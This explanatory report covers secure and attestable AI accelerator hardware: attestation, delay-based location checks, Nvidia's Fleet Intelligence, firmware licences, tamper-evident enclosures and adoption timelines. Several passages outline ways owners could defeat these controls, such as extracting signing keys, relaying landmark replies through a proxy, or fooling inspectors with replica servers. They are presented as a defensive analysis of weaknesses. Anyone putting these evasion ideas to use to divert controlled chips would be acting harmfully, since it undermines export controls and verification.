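# How quickly secure and attestable AI hardware could be adopted

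## What secure AI hardware is, and what counts as adoption

Secure AI hardware can give an outsider reliable evidence of which chip it is, what software it runs and, in some designs, where it is or how much work it has done. Governments and researchers have proposed using it to enforce export controls and to check that companies or countries follow rules about AI. Companies want it mainly to protect models and customer data from theft. Some of its features are already built into chips on sale today, but they are often switched off. Strong physical protection for chips this large and hot is still in development. Estimates of how long the industry would need to put such hardware into use range from a few months to about a dozen years, and the people making them are often talking about different things.

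### Who makes AI chips, and who wants proof from them

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators mount them in servers and wire the servers together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a typical scale for training a leading system.

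Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database compiled from company accounts and analysts' estimates. Outside China, the designers mostly have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google owns about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, three quarters of it in its own TPU chips, while the other large owners rely mainly on Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the computing they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. So the firm that builds a security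 feature into a chip, the cloud company that would have to switch it on, and the customer or government that wants the proof are usually separate organisations, each with its own reasons to adopt the feature quickly or slowly.

Governments' most immediate reason to want secure AI hardware is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip once it has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then sent them to China. The proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and report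 suspected diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). It is not yet law, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package. A more distant reason is a possible treaty on AI development, under which each side would want evidence of what the other's chips were doing.

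AI developers have a different worry, which is that anyone who copies a trained model's file has the model. Their customers may want to process health records or payrolls on machines that somebody else owns. Cryptographers could in principle settle some of these questions without special hardware, by proving mathematically that a computation ran as claimed. The think tank IFP judges that such methods still require far too much computation for AI workloads, which is why most proposals start from the chip.

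### How a chip proves which firmware it runs

Suppose a hospital group wants to run a diagnostic model on accelerators rented from a cloud company in another country. Before it sends any patient records, it wants to know that the chips are genuine and that their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls them, has no known vulnerabilities. Attestation provides stronger evidence of this than the cloud company's word, because each chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and the software it is running.

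At the factory, the maker embeds a secret signing key in a small protected part of the chip called the root of trust, which also checks the first software the chip runs. As many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging and testing, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*. Anyone who copied the key during that time could later forge the chip's statements.

When the chip powers up, the root of trust computes a hash of the first piece of firmware and stores it before that code runs. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The first piece then hashes the next, and so on up to the operating system. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of attestation, adds the condition that no layer may alter the record about itself. Otherwise, a loader that had been tampered with could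 replace its own hash with that of the original version.

The hospital's computer then sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip returns a report containing the nonce and the fingerprints, signed with its secret key. An old report would fail because it would contain the wrong nonce. A verifier, which may be the hospital's own software or an outside service, traces the chip's certificate back to the maker, confirms that the maker has not revoked it, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes much the same sequence for the H100's generation of chips. Nvidia supplies the approved fingerprints in signed files. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls these fingerprints "golden" measurements, and NVIDIA's *Reference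 Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* sets out the file format. If every check passes, the hospital releases the key that decrypts its data.

A match shows that the chip runs what its maker published, including any flaws, but only while the signing key stays secret. A chip can also produce flawless reports for years without anybody acting on them, because a person still has to decide what to do about the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues assign that decision to the relying party, which they distinguish from the verifier, who appraises the evidence.

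Stopping the cloud company from reading the records once they arrive takes a trusted execution environment as well as attestation. This is a protected area of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or change by ordinary means. The industry sells it as confidential computing. The H100 has dedicated circuits for this that encrypt traffic between the accelerator and the rest of the server. O'Gara and colleagues thought that protecting several linked accelerators at once would probably require similar circuits on the fast connections between them.

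Researchers use the wider term hardware-enabled mechanism for any feature in AI chips, or in the equipment around them, that verifies or enforces a rule about their use. Examples include a location check and an offline licence, which allows a chip a fixed amount of work and then slows or stops it until the owner obtains a new licence. Both would fail if the owner could rewrite the chip's protected memory or copy a secret key out of it. A secure accelerator is one whose built-in features let others rely on claims about its identity, software or use. How far they can rely on those claims depends on who is trying to cheat.

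### Three strengths of protection

Most commercial chip security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. For export controls and treaties, the chip must instead be secure against its owner, who has physical access to it and no time limit. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warns that companies did not typically design today's commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

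How much more a mechanism needs depends on the attacker, and CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A large listed company under a domestic reporting rule might be an example. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered.

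The cheapest protection is new firmware on existing chips. It uses the root of trust and other features already in the silicon but adds no physical defence, so it suits the minimally adversarial setting. Tamper-evident equipment shows marks of physical interference that an inspector can find. This deters attackers who fear exposure, so it suits the covertly adversarial setting, but inspectors must have access to the equipment. Attackers who do not mind being discovered will tamper anyway, so the openly adversarial setting calls for tamper-proof chips, which withstand interference without inspection.

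CNAS sketched these as successive stages of a rollout. The explicit pairing with the three kinds of attacker comes from a forecasting essay, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, which rightly calls the correspondence rough. CNAS itself suggested using early firmware licences in a hostile setting, as an extra precaution on exports to places where diversion is likely, and a weak lock there may still be better than none. Attackers can also change category, since a company that would never have opened a server may reconsider once the model inside is valuable enough.

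Engineers cannot make hardware absolutely tamper-proof. O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" as putting tampering beyond the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, which makes it a matter of degree. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose the most ambitious design, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. They would seal each accelerator in an enclosure with a second, secure processor that monitors everything going in and out. If sensors detected an intrusion, the system would wipe the secrets on both chips and permanently disable the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. They aim to resist attacks by states. They were confident that some version would work but unsure how secure it could be. One reason for doubt is that much of the research on physical defences concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas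 an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and any enclosure has to let that heat out.

The strength of a protection is separate from its location. A retrofit, which is an enclosure that technicians add to a finished server, might be only tamper-evident or might aim for much stronger protection. The same is true of features built into a new chip.

### From idea to use

A security feature that needs new silicon begins in research, where someone shows that it can work. In the design stage, engineers fit it into the plans for a particular chip generation. They must do this before the design freeze, after which adding a feature would delay the product. A factory then manufactures the chip, and assemblers build it into servers. For certification, an independent laboratory tests the security against a published standard, such as the US government's FIPS 140. This requires something finished to test,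 but it may overlap with manufacture. After shipment to the buyer, the equipment still has to be installed, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months can pass between delivery and the day a cluster of chips is running.

The last stage is activation, when an operator switches the feature on and someone relies on it. CNAS treats the gap before this stage as an advantage, saying that features governments mandate in powerful chips "need not be used immediately" and would be available in an emergency. But a feature can also be installed in millions of machines and never used. Activation also requires people and services outside the chip: a party to run the verifier, up-to-date reference values, and a rule for what happens when a check fails.

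Firmware for existing chips skips most of this and can be activated almost as soon as developers have written and tested it. An add-on enclosure must itself be designed, manufactured and certified, but it doesn't have to wait for the next generation of accelerators.

### Four measures of adoption

"Adopted" could refer to several points along this path. It could mean that secure accelerators are available to buy, or that they make up some share of new shipments. It could also mean that they make up some share of the installed base, meaning all accelerators in service, counted by number or by computing capacity. Or it could mean that, across some share of that base, operators have activated the security features and someone relies on the result.

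A hypothetical chip shows how far apart these measures of adoption can be. Suppose the chip goes on sale in January 2028, when the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity in service, none of it secure. Total accelerator shipments are 80 units that year and grow 50% each year after, and all existing hardware stays in service. Buyers move to the new chip quickly, but few turn on its security features until a rule requires them to in 2032.

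| Year | Capacity shipped | Secure share of shipments | Secure share of installed base, year end | Share of installed base activated and relied on, year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 80 | 25% | 11% | 0% |
| 2029 | 120 | 60% | 31% | 3% |
| 2030 | 180 | 90% | 53% | 10% |
| 2031 | 270 | 100% | 70% | 25% |
| 2032 | 405 | 100% | 80% | 55% |

The chip goes on sale in 2028. It accounts for most shipments in 2029 and most of the installed base at the end of 2030, but no one relies on the feature across more than half of the world's capacity until 2032. Any of these four dates could fairly be called the date the industry adopted it. Each of the last three columns traces a diffusion curve, the share of possible users who have taken up a technology over time, and the three curves have different shapes.

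Percentages also don't show how much legacy capacity remains. At the end of 2032, the legacy chips, those without the feature, still amount to 226 units, more than twice the world's total capacity when the secure chip went on sale. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about real chips, arguing that each year of delay adds to the pool of accelerators that are hardest to govern.

The right measure of adoption depends on the purpose. The hospital only needs a secure accelerator it can rent and a cloud company willing to turn on the security features. For an export rule that covers new sales, the relevant measure is shipments. For a treaty that limits large training runs, it is the capacity outside the scheme, so the parties would want the security features activated on nearly all installed chips, or the rest accounted for in some other way.

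Much of the disagreement over dates comes from mixing these measures with the three strengths of protection. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years for technical work at leading chip firms. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives six to twelve years for tamper-proof hardware, but that includes three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centres, which probably explains most of the gap.

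## The view that useful protection can be had in months from chips already installed

The shortest estimates assume that no new chips are needed. Many accelerators in service already hold a secret key and check their own firmware. Supporters argue that a software update could enable such a chip to prove roughly where it is, or make it refuse to run without a licence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has estimated that location checks could be put in place in as little as six months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, thought that existing chips could potentially support operating licences within a year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, allow about a year for each of the export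 checks they describe, one of which uses signal delay to calculate the maximum distance to a chip.

James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that he didn't expect the location update to be much work for Nvidia. By then, Nvidia had acknowledged that it could develop a system to transmit limited location information. On this view, the date of adoption depends mainly on when chipmakers, their customers and governments decide to use what the chips already contain.

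### What current accelerators can already do

The evidence is best for Nvidia. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept it in the Blackwell generation. Chips of both generations have a root of trust on the silicon, with a key fused into it, and can produce attestation reports. Their secure boot goes further than attestation by stopping the chip from running any firmware that Nvidia has not signed.

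NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing to a whole rack of linked chips, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Speed is also becoming a weaker reason to leave the feature off, since NVIDIA measured only a minimal slowdown when it ran a language model on Blackwell chips with the protection on. But the server's main processor must be an Intel or AMD model with matching protections, so an H100 in a server without one can't use confidential computing.

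Much less is clear about the other makers. CNAS lists AMD among the firms whose chips have many of the needed features. IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which looked at AMD's accelerators, concluded only that they probably contain a security processor that could support location checks. CNAS reports that Google already uses features on its chips to check remotely that nobody has compromised the ones in its own data centres. This is attestation in daily use at a very large company, but an outsider would still need Google to share the evidence and some reason to trust it.

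The claim that the hardware already exists is true for Nvidia chips from Hopper onwards, and plausible but less certain for AMD and Google chips. Nvidia's older chips, such as the A100, predate its confidential computing.

### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

GPS signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have built equipment that fakes them for about $200. Supporters of location checks therefore prefer to locate a chip by timing a message, because no message can travel faster than light.

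A chipmaker or regulator first sets up landmark servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a nonce, as in attestation, and starts a clock. Most accelerators cannot connect to the internet directly, so the server's main processor passes the nonce to the chip. The chip signs it with its secret key, and the processor sends the signed reply back. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature against the maker's records, and calculates the farthest away the chip could be. A separate technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends taking about 20 measurements in a row and using only the fastest, since congestion can only slow a message down.

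Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Each extra millisecond therefore allows another 100 km of distance. IAPS worked through an example with real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. In the example, a Japanese company has bought a controlled chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo. In one version the chip is there, and in the other the company has secretly resold it to a buyer in Shanghai.

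| Where the chip really is | Round trip to Osaka | Maximum distance | Actual distance, straight line | Can the landmark rule out China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | about 400 km | Yes |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | about 1,400 km | No |

The second result shows only that the owner has failed to prove the chip is outside China, which gives an official a reason to investigate. Even the first result leaves some doubt, because part of North Korea lies within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS dismissed the possibility that the chip was there, reasoning that a chip in such an isolated country could hardly reply so fast.

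In both cases the limit is far larger than the true distance, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. IAPS found that a message's round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An honest owner with a poor connection may therefore fail the test. The remedy is to put landmarks closer to the chips, particularly near restricted countries. A few landmarks would probably be enough for all of South America, but Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from Russia's Kaliningrad territory, so a landmark there could rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply came back within about one millisecond, including the time the chip took to sign it.

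Errors of this kind make cheating harder. A smuggler who delays the replies only makes the circle bigger, and the chip still fails. To pass, the smuggler has to make the replies faster, for instance by renting a private fibre line. Such a line, which IAPS worried about, removes only the detours and queues. Even with a perfectly straight cable from Shanghai to Osaka, the calculated limit would be about 1,400 km, so the landmark still could not rule out China. Private lines are a bigger threat to systems that estimate a chip's most likely position from typical internet speeds, because an unusually fast line would make the chip look closer than it is.

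Radio and laser links carry signals through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than the formula assumes. A regulator could guard against them by using the higher speed in the formula, but the chip that really is in Tokyo would then get a limit of about 1,400 km, which reaches into north-eastern China. IAPS expected that rule to often fail chips whose declared location is true, perhaps more than half the time.

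Researchers have tried the basic method on real hardware. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on H100s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that used delay measurements to check the location of a cloud GPU. The test accepted the true data-centre site and ruled out nine of 11 false ones.

Cost is unlikely to delay this. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size. A harder problem is that a chip can reply only when it is powered on and connected. If someone diverts it during shipping or from a warehouse, the landmarks receive no reply, which by itself does not reveal where the chip has gone.

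### Fleet Intelligence, the main test so far

Nvidia now offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that does much of this. When Nvidia described the service in December 2025, it said data-centre operators could choose whether to install it and stressed that its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. Reuters reported at about the same time that the software could infer which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026.

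The customer installs a small program on each server. It collects temperatures, faults and other readings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, but it can't change how the chip runs. It can also request an attestation report from the chip, daily or whenever the customer asks, and Nvidia's own service then checks the report. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but Nvidia offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This gap is important for protecting chips already installed, because Hopper chips have been in service longest of the three. The prototype on the H100, a Hopper chip, suggests that the hardware isn't what prevents Nvidia from offering attestation there.

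In November 2026 Nvidia began to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which was relaying a Bloomberg report. Partner status brings preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that did not enrol. On 30 November Nvidia said it would also require non-US cloud companies that specialise in AI, often called neoclouds, to use the service to show the US Commerce Department which chips they had and where. It also said that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported.

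A hundred thousand GPUs is about what one leading AI developer uses to train a single system. It is not much more than the 70,000 Blackwell chips that the United States approved for just two buyers, in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, in November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Millions of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are in service, so the tool probably covers no more than a few per cent of them. A hundred thousand is also close to one rough estimate of how many controlled GPUs smugglers took into China in 2024, although AI Frontiers gives a range from tens of thousands to a million.

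The figure of 100,000 chips comes closest to the last of the four measures of adoption, activation with someone relying on the result, because the software is running on these machines. A security feature can be present in the silicon without being used. But the figure overstates how many chips provide evidence for export control. Some may be Hopper chips, which the service cannot attest. Customers who enrolled by choice may have wanted only to spot overheating and faulty parts, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

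Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service was a poor defence against smuggling while it was voluntary, because anyone with something to hide could decline to take part. The new requirement closes part of that gap. A buyer in China who has smuggled chips still won't install the program. But if a cloud company in Malaysia has bought 2,000 chips and only 1,500 report, Nvidia and the Commerce Department know which customer to ask about the other 500.

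How well this will work is still unclear. Nvidia has not said when the neoclouds must comply or exactly how audits will check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Even if a chip is in an approved location, a customer who should not have access to it may still be renting it over the internet.

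The timing supports the narrowest claim of this view. Nvidia's location-checking software went from its first public description to more than 100,000 GPUs in about a year, and from general release to a partial requirement in under seven months. But the decision to use the technology seems to have taken longer than the engineering. IAPS had called software-based location checks feasible and cheap in 2024, and Nvidia announced the wider requirement only in the week that its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about smuggled chips.

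### Operating licences in firmware

Location checks and Fleet Intelligence only provide information, but an offline licence could stop a chip from working. The chip would stop by default once its permission ran out, even if the owner had disconnected it from the internet. Disconnecting the chip would block an "off" signal.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how this would work. The chip generates a nonce, and its owner passes it to a licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which each operation reduces. The chip never has to go online, because the owner could carry the messages back and forth on a storage device.

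His 2025 design builds this into new circuits, but his 2024 design does the licensing in firmware and needs only three features that are fairly common on modern chips. The chip must verify its firmware, or the owner could install a version that skips the licence check. It must also block a return to older firmware, because versions from before the update contain no check. It also needs secure memory that survives a loss of power, to record which licences the owner has already used. Petrie found public documents suggesting that the H100 has all three.

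This firmware is much easier to get onto new chips than onto old ones. A maker can load it before a chip leaves the factory. Once a chip is in use, its owner has to install the update, and an owner who expects the regulator to refuse a licence has a strong reason not to. Nvidia might be able to press owners by making technical support or new software depend on the update, but that would have little effect on a smuggler who already manages without official support. Licences within a year are therefore more realistic for new shipments than for chips already installed.

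Nvidia would also have to want expiring licences, or a government would have to require them. In August 2025 the company argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). An expiring licence would let somebody else decide whether a foreign customer's expensive machine keeps running, even though it is not a secret backdoor. Transformer describes a similar fear that location checks might lead foreign buyers to turn to Huawei. But Petrie saw a commercial argument for licences, since they might allow chipmakers to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise put out of reach.

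### What an owner with the chip in hand could do

The serious technical objection is that the suspect has physical access to the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, cite Nvidia's own white paper to point out that CNAS's general warning about commercial chip security also applies to Nvidia's confidential computing. They warn that an attacker might extract a chip's signing key with laboratory tools such as a focused ion beam, which can cut into and alter microscopic circuits. The attacker could then leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the landmarks while the accelerator worked in China. The computer's replies would carry valid signatures and arrive on time. Firmware licences have a similar weakness, since an attacker who bypassed the one place where the chip checks its licence could keep running the chip indefinitely.

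Nobody has shown how expensive this would be at scale. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and would be very hard to get at without highly specialised tools. Each chip has its own key, so a thief using physical methods would have to repeat the work for every chip. That might be too much trouble for a trader moving a few dozen GPUs, but a government that wanted 100,000 could afford to set up a laboratory to do it. If anyone found a way to extract keys with software alone, the cost per chip could fall to almost nothing.

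Tee and Happel propose to identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their program makes the chip's processing units compete to update a shared counter. The differences affect the order in which the units update it, and that order serves as a fingerprint. On 24 H200s, they matched a single new fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and matched every chip correctly when they used the better of two attempts.

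The idea is clever but a long way from a fix. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while checking location depends on differences of a few milliseconds. An attacker who ran the program just 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the chip an extra 2,900 km away. The authors want tests on many more chips, at different temperatures and over the chips' lifetime. They also intend the maker to record each chip's fingerprint before selling it, which can no longer be done for chips already installed.

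Supporters of early action mostly concede that a determined state could defeat these protections, but they argue that existing checks are so weak that even a flawed one would help. Recent cases give them some support. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as summarised by Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme fooled inspectors with replica servers that did not work but had the right labels and serial numbers. The trick would have failed if the inspectors had required each machine to sign a challenge, because a replica has no key to sign with.

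IAPS compares an imperfect location check to an email spam filter, which is useful even though skilled senders get past it. The comparison is fair as long as someone acts on the chips the check flags. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks on all controlled chips and saving video and on-site inspections for cases that look suspicious. The US export-control agency has few staff, so a cheap way to decide where to send them could be valuable even if it missed the best-organised smugglers.

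IAPS judged that such checks would deter companies with a lot to lose, and probably also smugglers who spend heavily but want to stay hidden. The judgement about companies seems sound, but the one about smugglers depends on key theft staying difficult, which nobody has tested against a well-funded attacker. These protections would be too weak on their own for a treaty between rival states, because each side would have the laboratories and the motive to break them.

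An early start might also make stronger hardware easier to introduce. Petrie's firmware licences would use the same legal rules and approval process as licences built into later chips, so officials could set these up and find problems with them while engineers worked on better protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats firmware features as imperfect measures that newer chips can improve on.

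Weak protection can be better or worse than none, depending on how people respond to it. If a government was going to allow an export anyway, a location check gives it a chance of noticing if the chips are diverted. But supporters also hope these features will allow sales to riskier buyers, where the case for weak protection is less convincing. If a government approved such a sale because the chips could report their location, and the buyer knew how to steal the keys, the government would have been better off refusing.

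## The view that add-on enclosures could be deployed in two to four years

Firmware cannot stop an owner from opening the server. People who hold the middle view would therefore fit existing accelerators with a physical barrier and a separate processor that monitors the accelerators' activity, rather than wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that operators could deploy this equipment within two to four years if it is easy to integrate.

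Add-on enclosures have advantages besides speed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a chip with built-in security has to both run and check AI workloads, and that its maker has commercial reasons to put performance first. A separate device can be much simpler, which makes it easier for both sides to examine. It is also cheaper to replace if someone finds a flaw, whereas replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

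### How a flexHEG would work

The most detailed design is the flexHEG, the sealed enclosure with its own monitoring processor. The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA also commissioned Petrie and Aarne's report.

The guarantee processor, which does the monitoring, sits between the accelerator and the rest of the data centre, where it can read, record, encrypt or block the data passing between them. For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favour putting it in the network card, which connects accelerators in different servers. Modern network cards already contain processors and encryption circuits, and some operators choose their own cards. Amazon, for example, fits its own in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. The guarantee processor can work without access to the accelerator's internals, so engineers could adapt the design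 to another maker's chips without learning all their proprietary details.

Some data bypasses the network card because accelerators that sit close together exchange it over faster links. On an H100, these links carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network. To check work done over them, the guarantee processor would also have to read samples of the accelerator's memory and recalculate some of the results. Nvidia lets outside devices read this memory directly, but in early 2025 its confidential computing mode blocked such access. Nvidia might therefore have to change its software before these checks could work alongside confidential computing.

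Suppose a treaty limits how many arithmetic operations may go into training a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own accelerator. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the processor attaches a list of every accelerator that contributed and its count. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the correct total is 3,000. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The separate entries show that 2,000 of B's total came from A. For a cluster with a million sources, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes accelerators normally exchange. The final signed statement could confirm that the total was under the limit without revealing anything else about the model.

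The enclosure protects this arrangement from tampering by the owner. It could surround one chip, a tray of several or a whole rack. One design embeds a mesh of fine conductors in the walls, so that drilling a hole changes the mesh's electrical properties. Another fills a metal case with radio waves and monitors how they travel, which changes when someone inserts a tool. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) demonstrated the radio method on servers.

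A battery would keep the sensors running if someone cut the power. If they detected an intrusion, the system would wipe its keys and could no longer sign valid statements. Destroying the accelerator as well is harder in a retrofit, because the microscopic fuses in the original proposal have to be part of the chip. A retrofit would more likely use capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the destruction circuit separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. That partly addresses Nvidia's worry about kill switches, though a rule enforced by the guarantee processor could still stop a chip from working.

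The rules are delivered as software updates. The processor accepts an update only if enough authorised parties have signed it, say four governments out of five, so no single government could impose a rule. An owner might ignore an unwelcome update, so the processor could require a new licence every three months, with each licence specifying the oldest version of the rules it works with. If the parties only want verification, updates can be voluntary, because each signed statement shows which rules the device was checking.

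Rival governments would also need to believe that the device contained no hidden way to spy on them or shut down their hardware. The designers would therefore publish the plans, and each side could scan randomly chosen processors to see whether they matched. If that were not enough, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each bloc could build its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if the two disagreed. The blocs could also supply separate enclosures, one inside the other.

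Making the design open is harder for the enclosure than for the processor. Engineers can prove some properties of software and circuit designs mathematically, but they have no comparable method for physical defences. Makers of the best existing enclosures for small security devices also publish very little about how those enclosures work, whereas a flexHEG enclosure would have to withstand attackers who had read its plans.

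### What the estimate assumes

Petrie and Aarne give no start date for their two-to-four-year estimate. They have in mind a dedicated outside project with a budget of $10 million to $100 million, and divide most of the work into four parts.

| Part of the project | Estimated effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Reliable records of what the accelerators did | about 24 |
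| Automatic checks of those records | 4–14 or more |

The total is roughly 42 to 92 person-years. If the work divided evenly, a team of 30 would need about one and a half to three years, plus time to combine and test the parts. The two-to-four-year estimate is therefore reasonable for a well-funded team that already exists. Petrie and Aarne wanted the equipment ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest data-centre construction projects. By their estimate, a team that started in January 2027 would finish between 2029 and 2031.

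The estimate is also for a project of limited scope. The project would produce a tamper-evident enclosure, with stronger protection as a lower priority, and would end with a first deployment at a leading AI data centre. That is closer to making the equipment available than to installing it on most of the world's accelerators.

Straightforward integration is a demanding condition, and cooling may be the hardest part of it. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the wall also surrounds the cooling plate, air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving a hole for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam for air, or a sealed loop of liquid that gives up its heat at the wall. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*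 (2024) lists cooling as an outstanding challenge, along with the fast data links that must also cross the wall.

All of this has to fit into standard trays and racks, with little effect on speed. Petrie and Aarne roughly calculate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take computing work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting only the traffic to the wider network about 0.5%. They guess that buyers would accept 1–2% above the normal cost, 5% if a regulation required it, and perhaps 20% with strong support from senior leaders.

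Repairs are another problem, because technicians cannot replace a failed accelerator without opening the enclosure and breaking the seal. Large enclosures are quicker to design, because they need not follow the shape of a particular chip, but they contain more parts that can fail. A manufacturer could include spare accelerators. This would be easier in an NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip complicates the routing for the rest. Petrie and Aarne did not know how often AI servers need maintenance and wanted somebody to find out. A server maker may also refuse to honor the warranty on a machine that another company has sealed or altered.

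If these problems turn out to be serious, the fallback is to wait for accelerator designers to build in the features, and the retrofit would no longer be faster. Two years looks optimistic for a project that depends on so many other companies' equipment. Four years is more believable, provided Nvidia or a large cloud company cooperates.

### Seals and inspections instead of tamper-proofing

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* shares that doubt and aims only to deter attackers who fear discovery. Tamper-evident seals, which need no battery or destruction circuit, may be enough for that. Petrie and Aarne thought a project could have a tamper-evident enclosure ready to deploy in one to three years by adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors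 use.

The original flexHEG devices were meant to be so secure that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. But by 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations.

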